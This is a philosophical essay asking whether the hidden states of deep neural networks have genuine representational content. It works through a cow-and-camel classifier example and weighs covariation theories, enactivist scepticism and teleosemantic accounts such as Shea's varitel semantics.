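# Do Deep Neural Networks Represent Anything? Satisfaction Conditions, Statistical Correlation and the Evidence from Errors

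## The argument and the ideas it uses

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the rules that connect the two by adjusting the numbers inside the network until its outputs come close, on average, to the answers in a set of examples. Researchers routinely call the network's internal states "representations" and say that a unit represents an edge, a face or a place name.

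In the philosophy of mind, "representation" has a stricter meaning. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and is false if the world is not that way. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that the engineering usage is useful for describing how a model encodes its input. They object when researchers draw conclusions about reality from it without explaining what makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another. The sceptical view is that nothing inside a deep network is a representation in the stricter sense, because training produces states that correlate with features of the data, and a correlation cannot be right or wrong about anything.

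### How a network learns

A network's units form layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation. The program takes the activations of the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $g$:

$$a_n^{l} = g\Big(\sum_m w_{nm}^{l}\,a_m^{l-1}\Big)$$

Here $a_n^{l}$ is the activation of unit $n$ in layer $l$. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives the rectified linear function as an example of $g$. It keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last holds the output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cow. The dispute is mostly about the units in between, called "hidden" units.

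Training needs a score to improve. The loss on a single example measures how far the output lies from the target, and training reduces the average over all $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on the $i$-th input, and $y_i$ for the target. When the task is to sort inputs into classes, $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if it is 0.5, and about 3.00 nats if it is 0.05.

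Gradient descent is the method that brings the average down. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew a little. The algorithm moves every weight a short way against its slope:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

The small positive number $\eta$ sets the length of the step. A procedure called backpropagation computes the slopes by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples rather than the whole set. Training stops when the loss has almost stopped falling, which puts the weights near a minimum, though not necessarily the lowest one. Neither formula has a term for what a hidden unit should stand for. The targets specify only the output, and the hidden units take whatever values help to lower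 the loss.

### Content, correctness and correlation

Content is what a state represents, either as being the case or as something to be brought about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it as what people say, think, believe, desire or hope for. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as ink on paper, firing neurons or a pattern of activations. Two vehicles can have the same content, as an English sentence and its French translation do.

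Any state with content has a satisfaction condition, which is how things must be for the state to be correct, if it describes the world, or fulfilled, if it directs action. A belief that today is sunny is correct only if today is sunny, while a desire for chocolate describes nothing and is fulfilled by getting chocolate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* uses "indicative" and "imperative" for the same contrast. If they had content, a hidden state in an image classifier would describe something, and a state in a program that steers a robot might direct action. The sceptic's doubt applies to both. A state that regularly comes before a left turn correlates with left turns, but this leaves open whether it directs the robot to turn left.

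A state misrepresents when it keeps its content but its satisfaction condition fails. Many philosophers, among them Paul Grice, treat the capacity to misrepresent as a mark of genuine representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). Signs such as smoke lack this capacity. Given the usual background, smoke in a forest means there is a fire, and if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean one. The sentence "Colleen has measles", by contrast, keeps its meaning when Colleen is well. The philosopher Fred Dretske reserved the word "indicate" for the smoke-like relation. On his definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and its probability given the state is 1. Indication can therefore never be mistaken, so Dretske concluded that representation must be something else.

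"Content of its own" means content that does not depend on people's agreement. A percent sign means percent because people agreed that it should, and philosophers call such meaning derived. They usually take thoughts to have content without any such agreement. A network's inputs and outputs have derived meaning. In Duede's example, a row of numbers stands for a player's height, weight and points per game because people interpret it that way. Nobody made a comparable agreement about hidden units.

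What hidden units do have, beyond dispute, is covariation with features of the input. Mutual information measures it. For a state $S$ and a feature $F$ it is

$$I(S;F) = \sum_{s,f} \Pr(s,f)\,\log_2 \frac{\Pr(f \mid s)}{\Pr(f)}$$

where the sum runs over every combination of values. The result is zero if the state and the feature are independent. If the feature is a yes-or-no matter with even odds, the most that any state can carry about it is 1 bit. The measure is symmetric: a photograph's label carries exactly as much information about the unit as the unit carries about the label. Representation runs one way only, since a thought about a dog represents the dog and the dog does not represent the thought. So mutual information by itself cannot be the whole of the relation.

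### The argument in four steps

The numbered version here is a reconstruction, and different writers hold its different parts.

1. A state has content only if it has a satisfaction condition, and that condition must be able to fail while the state keeps its content.
2. Covariation between a state and a feature does not by itself fix any such condition.
3. Training a deep network yields only states that covary with features of the data, at weights near a minimum of the loss.
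4. So the network's states have no content of their own, and what people call its errors are errors only by the labels that people supplied.

Most philosophers who try to explain content in natural terms agree that a representation must have a satisfaction condition that it can fail to meet. Landau and Keren take the claim that covariation fixes no such condition from Jerry Fodor's work of the 1980s and apply it to machine learning. They argue against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that large models trained on different data come to represent the same underlying reality. The main evidence for this hypothesis is that when two inputs produce similar activations in one model, they also do so in the other. Landau and Keren reply that this shared structure doesn't determine what any state in either model is about, or which of its activations are mistakes.

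The claim about training has less support in earlier work. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) come closest in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where they write that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". But they object that networks pick up the wrong correlations, and they propose a training method meant to pick up better ones. They do not claim that correlations are all a trained network has. The argument needs that stronger claim, because without "only" in premise 3, something other than covariation might fix the satisfaction condition and the conclusion would not follow.

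### Cows, camels and grass

Arjovsky and colleagues also supply a good test case. They imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network succeeds by sorting the landscapes, and then it fails on cows photographed on sandy beaches. Exact numbers make the case sharper. Let the training set hold 1,000 photographs:

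| | On grass | On sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The 95% match between animal and background has a precedent in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), a set of small synthetic problems for testing learning methods. Its cow-and-camel problem uses background probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 in three datasets and scales the animal's features down to a hundredth to make the background much easier to learn.

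Suppose that a network contains a unit that fires at grass and at nothing else. Read as a verdict of "cow", its firing is right on 475 cows and its silence on 475 camels, which makes 950 photographs out of 1,000. Now suppose that a second network contains a noisy detector of cow shapes, which errs on 5% of cows and 5% of camels whatever the background. It is also right on 950. If each network gives probability 0.95 to its verdict, the average loss is the same for both:

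$$-0.95\,\ln 0.95 \;-\; 0.05\,\ln 0.05 \;\approx\; 0.199 \text{ nats}$$

The detectors also have the same mutual information with the label. The label has 1 bit of uncertainty and a loss of 0.199 nats is about 0.29 bits, so each detector carries about 0.71 bits of information about cows.

Training cannot tell the two cues apart either, if it meets them one at a time. Take a classifier with a single weight $w$ and a cue $c$, where $c$ is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and let it give "cow" the probability $1/(1+e^{-wc})$. At $w = 0$ every photograph gets 0.5 and the slope of the average loss is $-0.45$, so gradient descent raises the weight. It goes on raising it until $w$ is close to 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19, where the slope is zero and the probability is exactly 0.95. Put the shape detector's verdict in place of the grass cue and nothing in this calculation changes, because cue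 and label still agree on 950 photographs and disagree on 50. (A classifier with access to both cues would give them equal weight and reach a lower loss, about 0.083 nats. Real networks usually have many cues to draw on.)

The shape detector will probably fire for a cow on a beach, but the grass unit will not. People who call the grass unit the cow unit will say that it missed a cow. It could instead be a grass detector that responded correctly, and both descriptions fit everything the unit did in training. Under the labels, its failure to fire is a miss, as it was for the 25 cows on sand in the training set. But people assigned those labels, so they don't show by themselves which description is right.

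Better data would help with the practical problem. Suppose that in a second collection only 80% of the cows stand on grass and 80% of the camels on sand. The best weight for the grass cue would then be about 1.39 in the new collection and 2.94 in the old one, while the best weight for the shape cue would be 2.94 in both. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every collection, so it favours shape over grass. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of the method on text, states that the misleading correlation has to vary across the training sets while the useful one stays constant. A single set of 1,000 photographs has no such variation. A sceptic about representation can also accept the method without changing position, because it only produces a state that covaries with cows more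 steadily.

### The disjunction problem

The trouble with the beach photograph is an instance of a general problem that Fodor named in 1984. In his stock example, a state fires when its owner sees a horse, but one dark night it fires when a cow walks past. The natural description is that the state means "horse" and its owner has made a mistake. But if a state means whatever it covaries with, this one means "horse or cow seen at night", because that condition covers every firing, including the apparent mistake. The cow met that condition, so the state was correct. Any other cause, such as a mule in fog, could be added to the condition in the same way, so error would be impossible.

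The disjunction problem is the main support for premise 2. Content requires a condition that can fail, and the crude covariation theory never provides one.

Many people will accept what that theory implies about the grass unit. The unit fires at cows on grass and camels on grass, which are the only images of grass in this data set. It carries a full bit about grass and 0.71 bits about cows, so under the theory it represents grass and was correct not to fire at the beach. But the same reasoning implies that the shape detector makes no errors either, which is harder to accept. Its 25 false alarms and 25 misses all have some cause. The false alarms might be camels whose humps are behind a bush, and the misses might be cows that face the camera. The detector would then fire at exactly those images that show a cow from the side or a camel with its hump out of sight. Under the theory, it would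 represent that unnamed category without error, even though it has a 5% error rate as a cow detector.

Subtler theories of covariation do better than the crude one. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, study theories that assign content by probabilities and causes alone. One of them gives a state the content that is most probable when the state fires, and for the shape detector "cow or camel" then beats "cow", with a probability of 1 against 0.95. Another turns the question round and asks which content makes the firing most probable. Given a cow the shape detector fires with probability 0.95, given a camel with 0.05, and given "cow or camel" with 0.50. Of these candidates "cow" now wins, and the 25 firings at camels are errors after all. (A narrower candidate such as "cow seen from the side" would score higher still.)

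The theory that had just recovered "cow" runs into a second difficulty, which philosophers call the distality problem. A cow affects the detector only through the pattern of pixels it leaves in the photograph, and that pattern makes the firing more probable than the cow does, so the theory now implies that the detector represents pixels. Roche and Sober test eight basic theories and 240 combinations of them. Some handle disjunctions and others handle distality, but none handles both. A theory passes a test if it gives the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities, so failing counts heavily against it. They found one further measure, built on squared probabilities, that passes both tests, but it fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test and they do not recommend it.

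No one has proved the premise that covariation fixes no satisfaction condition. A proof would have to show that every possible function of the probabilities fails, and Roche and Sober want the search for one that works to continue. But they do show that the obvious candidates fail, including a theory built on mutual information, and that is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who derives content from a correlation.

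### Where rival views leave the argument

Defenders of a purely probabilistic theory of content reject premise 2. Most other opponents of the sceptic accept it and look for something besides covariation.

One group finds it in history. Dretske's considered view was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a damaged heart does. If training gives hidden states functions in this sense, then premise 3 is false, because training yields more than covariation. Landau and Keren cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that learning and feedback can supply such functions without biological evolution. Fodor objected to an earlier version of this idea, on which a learner acquires the content "dog" during a period of instruction and can err only afterwards. He pointed out that a fox shown on the last day of instruction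 would have set off the same state, so the pupil might as well have learned "fox or dog". Choosing "dog" because the teacher had dogs in mind makes the content of the pupil's state depend on the content of the teacher's thoughts.

Others reject the same premise because they think what a signal means depends on how it is used. In Ruth Millikan's standard example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and the other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving only helps if there is danger, and it can mean this even if most slaps are false alarms. Whether later layers of a network use earlier ones in a comparable way is partly an empirical question. Fodor's own solution also added a condition to covariation, a dependence between causal laws. Cows at night trigger the horse state only because horses do, and not the other way round.

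A stricter school strengthens premise 1 by requiring errors that the system itself can detect. Its members may agree with the sceptic about a classifier that is never affected by the consequences of its outputs, but reject premise 3 for a system that is.

Philosophers who treat content as a description supplied by an interpreter can grant all three premises but reject the conclusion's contrast between content that a state has of its own and content that people supply. On their view, brain states have no content of their own either, so lacking it does not distinguish networks from brains.

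A more direct worry about premise 3 needs no theory of content. The premise infers what the trained network contains from what training minimises. The grass unit and the shape detector have the same loss and the same mutual information with the label, but they relate differently to the rest of the picture. The grass unit carries 1 bit of information about the background, while the shape detector carries about 0.55. A low loss is compatible with either, so it cannot show on its own that the network contains nothing more than covariation.

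## The case that networks have correlations and no content

The philosophers who argue hardest for premise 2, that covariation fixes no satisfaction condition, write about animals rather than computers. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin defend a radical form of enactivism, a family of theories that treat cognition as an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. They hold that basic minds, those that work without language, have no inner representations, whereas most of cognitive science uses such representations to explain perception and memory. Their claim covers most animals and much of human perceiving, imagining and remembering.

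### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin use the notion of content in premise 1. According to Matthen's *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, they understand content as "conditions of satisfaction" and hold that anything worth calling content has properties such as truth, reference and implication. Covariation has none of these. The rings in a tree trunk covary with the tree's age, but they are neither true nor false, and they don't imply anything in the way that one statement implies another. Salis (2022) argues in *The given and the hard problem of content* that covariance is a perfectly good scientific relation but does not constitute content. Anyone who wants to explain content in natural terms must therefore say what has to be added to covariation. Hutto and Myin call this the hard problem of content, and they think nobody has solved it for basic minds.

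The usual answer is that natural selection or learning turns correlation into content. Hutto and Myin agree that both matter, but as explanations of which features of the world an organism responds to. On their account, well-adjusted neural activity lets the organism respond to those features without representing them.

Crickets walk towards the song of a mate and ignore other noises because ancestors that did so left more offspring. This explanation does not require any state in the cricket that represents that a mate is over there. A cricket that walks up to a loudspeaker playing the song has wasted its effort, but it need not have had a false internal state.

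A sceptic can describe the cow classifier in the same way. Gradient descent raised the weight on the grass cue because this lowered the loss, so the output "cow" now follows pictures of grass. An inner claim that the picture shows a cow would add nothing to that explanation. (Whether training also gives the state a function is a dispute of its own.)

Hutto and Myin's argument extends easily from crickets to machines, because they draw on robotics themselves. One of their models is a robot that Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s to wander about without hitting things. Every second, its sonar program turns echoes into a set of readings. One routine checks whether anything is directly ahead and, if so, sends a message to halt, while another computes a force that pushes the robot away from obstacles. Brooks denied that the robot used representations in the traditional sense and wrote that at most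 "one number is passed from a process to another". Matthen objects that nobody could understand why the halting routine is there without knowing that it prevents collisions. That objection is fair for the robot, whose designer included the routine for that purpose, but it is weaker for a hidden unit, because no designer chose it.

According to Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, Hutto and Myin accept that human thought has truth conditions as far as it involves concepts and public symbols. They think content arises when people master social and linguistic practices and internalise the symbols they share. They also allow that basic minds are directed at things, in the sense that a whole organism's behaviour can have a target. An image classifier does not behave towards anything, so it seems not to meet even this standard. Language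 models are harder to classify because their training text is a product of the practices from which Hutto and Myin think content arises, and the hard problem alone doesn't settle whether learning from that text amounts to taking part in them.

### Polynomials and brittleness

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) reach a similar verdict from engineering in *Making AI Meaningful Again*. They describe a neural network as "a very large polynomial" that a training algorithm estimates by optimisation. A polynomial is a sum of weighted products of variables, such as $3x^2 + 2xy$. On their account, the network is nothing more than this and has no prior knowledge of objects, processes or causes. Networks that handle language, they write, "rely exclusively on just those correlations" in their training material. Premise 3 needs this claim of exclusive reliance, which Arjovsky and colleagues did not make.

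A network that uses the rectified linear function is not strictly a polynomial, because its output has corners and a polynomial's graph is smooth. The error matters little, since polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like over a bounded range of inputs. But this also means that describing a system as a polynomial can't settle whether it has content. If a neuron's firing rate depends continuously on its inputs, a polynomial can approximate that too, and few people would conclude from this that brains have no thoughts about anything.

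Landgrebe and Smith also argue from the brittleness of networks. They cite research in which image networks picked up surface regularities, such as the green grass behind cows and the grey asphalt behind cars. They also mention a network that mistook a flagpole for a Labrador after a very slight change to the picture. Such changes don't fool people. Landgrebe and Smith infer that networks are easily fooled because they do not learn "what the images are about".

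The inference from brittleness to a lack of content confuses reliable covariation with content, which Hutto and Myin keep apart. The shape detector from the earlier example still responds to cows on beaches, and the grass unit does not. If brittleness shows a lack of content, the shape detector's reliability should be evidence that it has some, but for Hutto and Myin even reliable covariation is not content. The grass unit's failure to respond at the beach also does not show that it lacks a satisfaction condition, since a unit that represented grass would not respond there either. Brittleness is good evidence about which feature a state tracks, but it does little to show that the state has no content.

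Another difficulty is that Landgrebe and Smith define meaning, in a footnote, as the relevance to actions and thoughts that humans attribute to the stimuli they encounter. By that definition, a network could not have meaning of its own however well it performed, so its brittleness would be irrelevant.

Their remedy raises the same doubt. They propose joining networks to a logical system that contains hand-written definitions of the things in some domain. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that German insurers use such a system to check repair bills, with an error rate below 0.3%. That may be a better product, but the symbol for a boat in such a system means "boat" because a person defined it that way, so its content is as derived as the percent sign's.

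### What became of the claims about translation

*Making AI Meaningful Again* also claims that networks performed badly in 2019. Its main example is the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers had introduced for translation two years earlier. The Transformer scored 28.4 for English to German and 41.8 for English to French on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. Landgrebe and Smith called these scores low and blamed them on a lack of "semantic dimensions" in the network's vectors. They said an average bilingual speaker would score 75 to 85, but gave no source.

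They also listed particular failures. On 7 January 2019, Google Translate translated a German sentence about ordering someone named Mehl to run as "We have ordered flour to run", since *Mehl* is also the German word for flour. They held that a network could not draw the inference needed to tell what "it" refers to in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow".

Some of this rested on a misdescription of the Transformer. The Transformer keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers for every word or piece of a word, and its layers combine these vectors across the sentence. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it turns each sentence into one such vector and so loses the relations between its words. Most of the rest is out of date. Language models with the same basic design now process many pages at once and usually handle pronouns like the one in the cat sentence. Landgrebe and Smith themselves attributed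 the flour mistake to a shortage of examples, which more data can fix.

Better translations do not show that networks have content, because a sceptic can attribute them to richer correlations. The hard problem of content never depended on networks performing badly, but the argument from brittleness did, and it gets weaker as each kind of failure disappears.

### Habits instead of symbols

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) write that networks compete with humans at understanding and generating text, but reject the idea that networks encode representations of external things. They criticise a picture of the mind based on the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to rules. Whoever builds such a machine decides what a 1 in a given cell stands for. In a deep network, people decide only what the inputs and outputs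 stand for, and researchers then suppose that the network has learned symbols of its own in between. Beckmann and colleagues find little technical evidence for this and think that researchers have carried the idea over from a theory of the human mind.

Engineers can take the activations from a late layer of a trained image network, called an embedding, and use them as input for another task. This works well, which suggests that the embedding represents something. Beckmann and colleagues reply that an embedding belongs to one particular image, not to a general property, and that nobody can recover the image exactly from it. The embedding contains material useful for several tasks, and if it represents anything, it does so for the engineer who picked it out.

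Beckmann and colleagues offer an account that replaces symbols with ideas from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes first-person experience. Maurice Merleau-Ponty wrote that a blind man who is used to his cane feels objects at its tip, rather than working out their position from the pressure on his hand. Beckmann and colleagues compare the way past experience forms this habit with the way training forms a network's weights. They add that a network trained only on upright faces fails when the faces are upside down. They argue that it could have undone the rotation at once if it had translated faces into symbols.

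These are reasons to doubt that networks contain symbols, but they don't show that networks lack content, because symbols are only one kind of vehicle for it. A pattern spread over thousands of units might have a satisfaction condition even if nobody can break it down into symbols. The point about recovering the image also proves little, since nobody can recover a photograph from the sentence "a cow is standing on a beach", and the sentence is still true or false. Phenomenologists also set aside the question of whether an external world exists. A satisfaction condition is a condition on the world, so their method cannot settle whether a network's states have one. Beckmann and colleagues themselves allow engineers to keep using the language of representation for some processes.

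*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu 2026) gives the sceptic a better formulation by adding a middle category between covariation and content. A "statistical encoding", such as an embedding or a hidden activation, compresses the regularities in a body of data and supports operations that respect them. This is much more than a tree ring has, and it explains the engineers' success. For a state to have content in Wu's sense, the system must also use it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and a mismatch must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only for an observer. An encoding does not become content by growing more complex. The sceptic can therefore deny that networks have content without claiming that they have only bare correlations. But premise 3 requires that the process that produces encodings does not also produce content, and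 Wu leaves that question open.

### Korbak's reply

Korbak (2019), in *Unsupervised learning and the natural origins of content*, argues that unsupervised learning, which is training on raw data without human labels, can produce states with content. A language model, for instance, learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the correct answer is already in the text. Korbak supports the claim with research on language models and with Brian Skyrms's work on how signals acquire meaning.

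In a simple game of the kind Skyrms studies, one animal sees either a hawk or a snake, with equal probability, and makes one of two calls. Another animal hears the call and either hides in a bush or climbs a tree. Hiding works against hawks and climbing against snakes, and both animals benefit if the response is right. At first they call and respond at random, so the calls carry no information and the response is right half the time. After each success, both become a little more likely to do the same again. In the end one call goes with hawks and the other with snakes, although nobody agreed on a code or labelled the calls. Each call then carries 1 bit of information about the predator, and the response is always right.

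The game also allows for something like error. If the caller mistakenly gives the hawk call for a snake, its partner hides in the wrong place and both are worse off. The disjunction problem arises here too, since the call might mean "hawk, or snake when the caller is mistaken", but the payoffs give a reason to exclude the snake from the call's meaning.

Hutto and Myin can resist this example as they resist the cricket. Learning explains why the call leads to hiding, but they may say that the call causes the hiding without stating anything. With language models, the sceptic must at least reword step 4, since nobody labelled the data. But people wrote the text and chose the loss, so the sceptic can still trace the standard of correctness back to them. The standard applied in training is about which word comes next, so further argument is needed to establish whether a model's states can be wrong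 about anything besides words.

Korbak's other objection is more damaging, because it concerns the consistency of the sceptic's position. Hutto and Myin criticise predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its mistakes. They argue that the theory assumes what it should explain, because a prediction needs content to be mistaken, but the brain is supposed to acquire its content by correcting predictions. Korbak replies that their own account of how content emerges makes an equivalent assumption, that at some point in the past creatures whose minds had no content built up practices that had content.

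*Continuity skepticism in doubt*, a chapter from the radical enactivist side, addresses the charge that such an account is incoherent given the hard problem. The account need not be incoherent, because the hard problem shows that covariation is not enough for content, and a community of speakers has more than covariation: its members correct one another. But the earliest corrections came from creatures that had no content either. If contentless corrections among people can add up to content, the sceptic needs a reason why contentless corrections to a network's weights never could. One possible reason is that speakers correct each other and act together in a shared world, while correction in training runs one way. That may be a real difference, but it does not follow from the hard problem. Wu finds the same gap in both enactivism and the theories that derive content from selection. To explain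 the first representation, both use concepts that apply only to a system already organised to represent.

### Would the argument deny content to brains?

The activity of neurons covaries with the presence of edges and faces, evolution and learning adjusted their connections, and nobody assigned them meanings. If a network's hidden states lack content for the same reasons, the brain's states seem to lack it too. Many people will take this as a sign that the argument contains a mistake.

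Hutto and Myin accept the consequence. They start from the philosopher Rosa Cao's study of what one neuron's signal could convey to another. Cao concluded that it would convey hardly more than "I'm active!", and compared the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows rules for handling Chinese characters without understanding them. But she allowed that whole brain areas may carry minimal semantic information. Hutto and Myin extend her conclusion about single neurons to all neural activity, and say that "contentless covariance" is the only notion of information they need.

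This is consistent, but Schlicht and Starzak ask what neural processing contributes to perception if it does not produce representations. Hutto and Myin answer that it influences and mediates the organism's responses and keeps them attuned to the world. Matthen doubts that this accounts for what animals learn. A dog that has learned to expect food at five o'clock will sit by its bowl, pester its owner, and whine and slobber if no food arrives. One learned association controls all these behaviours, and Matthen thinks a stored representation explains this versatility better than a rewiring of each response. His argument would apply equally to a network in which one internal state guided many different outputs.

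Landgrebe and Smith cannot consistently accept the consequence. They say that people assign meanings through mechanisms that evolution hardwired into the brain, and they point to infants who know a good deal about solid objects before they learn any grammar. Their position therefore requires evolution to give brains a capacity for meaning that training cannot give networks. Hutto and Myin deny that evolution does this, so a sceptic who relies on both has to choose between them. If blind selection cannot produce meaning, hidden units have no less meaning than neurons do. If it can, the sceptic must explain why gradient descent can't, and the lack of innate knowledge in the networks of 2019 is a weak reason.

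Matthen would accept premise 2 and still hold that brains have content. Suppose that Sally has one state that covaries with rain and another that covaries with the fact that if it rains, the match is off. These correlations alone do not ensure that she will expect the match to be off. If she regularly forms the right expectation in such cases, it is because her mind handles its states in a way that fits what they are about. For Matthen, this organisation gives the states their content, and the information they carry can be ordinary covariation. He argues that the hard problem of content gives no reason to look for a richer kind of information. The problem also does not rule out a network being organised in the same way.

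Hutto and Myin's position is therefore the consistent form of the sceptical case, and it does not apply only to networks. On this view, people differ from networks because of the practices they take part in, not because of anything in their neurons. A sceptic who denies content to every possible network has to show that none could take part in such practices, and neither the hard problem nor the mathematics of training shows this.

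## Training as a source of correctness conditions

Philosophers who agree that a correlation cannot be right or wrong often look to a state's history for a standard of correctness. Hearts, for example, exist today because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's selected function, the effect that explains through past selection or learning why a part is there. The thumping noise is not part of this function because it did nothing for those animals. A heart that stops still has the function but fails to perform it.

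Teleosemantics is the view that an inner state's content comes from the function that selection or learning gave it. If a state has the function of responding to cows, it can fail to perform that function, and the failure is a misrepresentation. If training can give a hidden unit such a function, premise 3 is false.

### Three accounts of a frog's mistake

When a frog sees a small, dark, moving thing, often a fly, a state in its visual system triggers a flick of its tongue. Suppose the frog snaps at a black pellet that an experimenter rolls past it. Whether the state was wrong depends on its function, and Dretske, Millikan and Neander give different accounts of that function.

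Dretske's view that a state represents what it has the function of indicating faces the distality problem, as he recognized. The frog's state indicates a fly by indicating a pattern of light on the eye, and selection for indicating one was also selection for indicating the other. If the state's function is to indicate the pattern, the frog made no mistake about the pellet, because the pellet produced that pattern. In 1986 Dretske proposed that learning could solve this problem. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, such as its smell or sound, then no fixed list of nearby signs covers everything the state has the function of indicating, and the distant thing is the only remaining candidate.

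Critics dispute whether Dretske's appeal to learning works, and it would imply that innate senses cannot misrepresent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, though he still held that the kind of content that explains behaviour has to come from it. The proposal also fits image classifiers badly, because their learning stops when training ends, and the pixel patterns that excite a given unit then form a long but fixed list.

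Millikan finds a signal's content by looking at what uses the signal. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal and the machinery that catches prey consumes it. She considers the past occasions when the consumer's response helped frogs survive, and asks what had to be true for it to help in the usual way. There had to be food in front of the frog, so the signal means roughly "food here", and it was false when the pellet rolled past. It would mean this even if most small dark things were inedible, as long as enough of them were food.

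On Neander's account, a sensory state represents a condition if selection favoured the visual system for producing the state in response to that condition. To exclude the light on the eye, she adds that the system must respond to the light as a means of responding to the more distant thing, and not the other way round. A fly's nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, so selection cannot have favoured the visual system for responding to it. The frog's state means "something small, dark and moving", which was true of the pellet. Mistakes are still possible, since a frog with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

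### Shea's varitel semantics

Shea's (2018) varitel semantics, set out in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, is the version that suits networks best, because the functions it relies on can come from learning within a single system's lifetime. It starts with what the whole system achieves and then turns to the system's internal states.

An outcome is a "task function" of a system if it meets two conditions:

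1. The system produces the outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
2. Producing the outcome in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now, through natural selection, through learning from feedback or, in an organism, by keeping that individual alive.

A squirrel that reaches a bird feeder despite wind, falls and a protective collar is getting food robustly. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not do so robustly, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. The bacterium *E. coli* shows how survival can be a source of functions. When it detects more of a harmful chemical, it tumbles and swims off in a new direction, and it can keep doing this because doing so has kept it alive.

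Shea restricts the second condition to these three processes because a looser rule would count too many effects as functions. A leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but leaking is not its function. He also allows deliberate design to replace the second condition, but a function that comes from design depends on what the designer had in mind, so it cannot explain where content originally comes from. The sceptic already grants that engineers wanted a cow classifier, but only learning from feedback could give the classifier content of its own.

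The system's inner components must also stand in some relation to the world that the system can exploit. This is often a correlation, but it can also be a structural correspondence, where relations among the components mirror relations among things outside the system. Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region where particular cells fire at particular places and the relations between cells match the relations between places, as on a map.

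Content is the relation that explains how the system performed its task function. Rupert (2021), in a response to the book *Representation in Cognitive Science* that shares its title, gives a simple illustration. People learn to sort images into two kinds, A and B, and develop internal units, some of which become active for As and others for Bs. Because these correlations hold during training, the learners often sort correctly, and the rewards for doing so entrench the sorting procedure. The units therefore represent the As and Bs.

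### What the grass unit represents

In the cow classifier, the outcome to explain is the answer "cow" for photographs of cows. A network with only the grass unit would fail Shea's robustness condition. He counts a state that responds at both 20°C and 19.5°C as responding to one type of input, and photographs of different grassy scenes are likewise one type of input to a system that reacts only to grass. If the network also uses a second cue, such as horns, it reaches the answer from different types of input, and the loss has shaped its disposition to do so.

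The unit's firing correlates perfectly with grass and less well with cows, but the low loss came from finding cows. The correlation with cows explains that success directly, while the correlation with grass explains it only if we add that cows usually stand on grass. On Shea's theory, the relation that explains the success without depending on another relation determines what the unit represents, so the unit represents cows. If not firing means "no cow", the unit was wrong about 50 of the 1,000 training photographs, and it is wrong again about the cow on the beach.

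Millikan's theory gives the same result, because the layers that use the unit do well only if there is a cow. Neander's theory does not, because a cow without grass has no effect on the unit. The unit's function can then only be to respond to grass, so its response to the beach was correct. It would be in error only if something like a corrupted weight made it fire at sand. This is the same disagreement as the one over the pellet, and nothing about networks resolves it. Still, each theory gives the unit a condition that it can fail to meet, which the crude covariation theory could not do.

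Hutto and Myin would reply that the history of training explains the unit's behaviour without any content. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, concedes that a complete causal description of a system's inner workings need not mention content. But that description would be the same in any surroundings, and it leaves out how those workings solve a problem in the outside world. The unit's relation to cows, unlike a list of the classifier's weights, explains why the network is good at finding cows in this collection and would be bad at it in another. Hutto and Myin can accept this relation and refuse to call it content, but they then need a reason other than the lack of a standard of success, because the history of training has supplied that standard.

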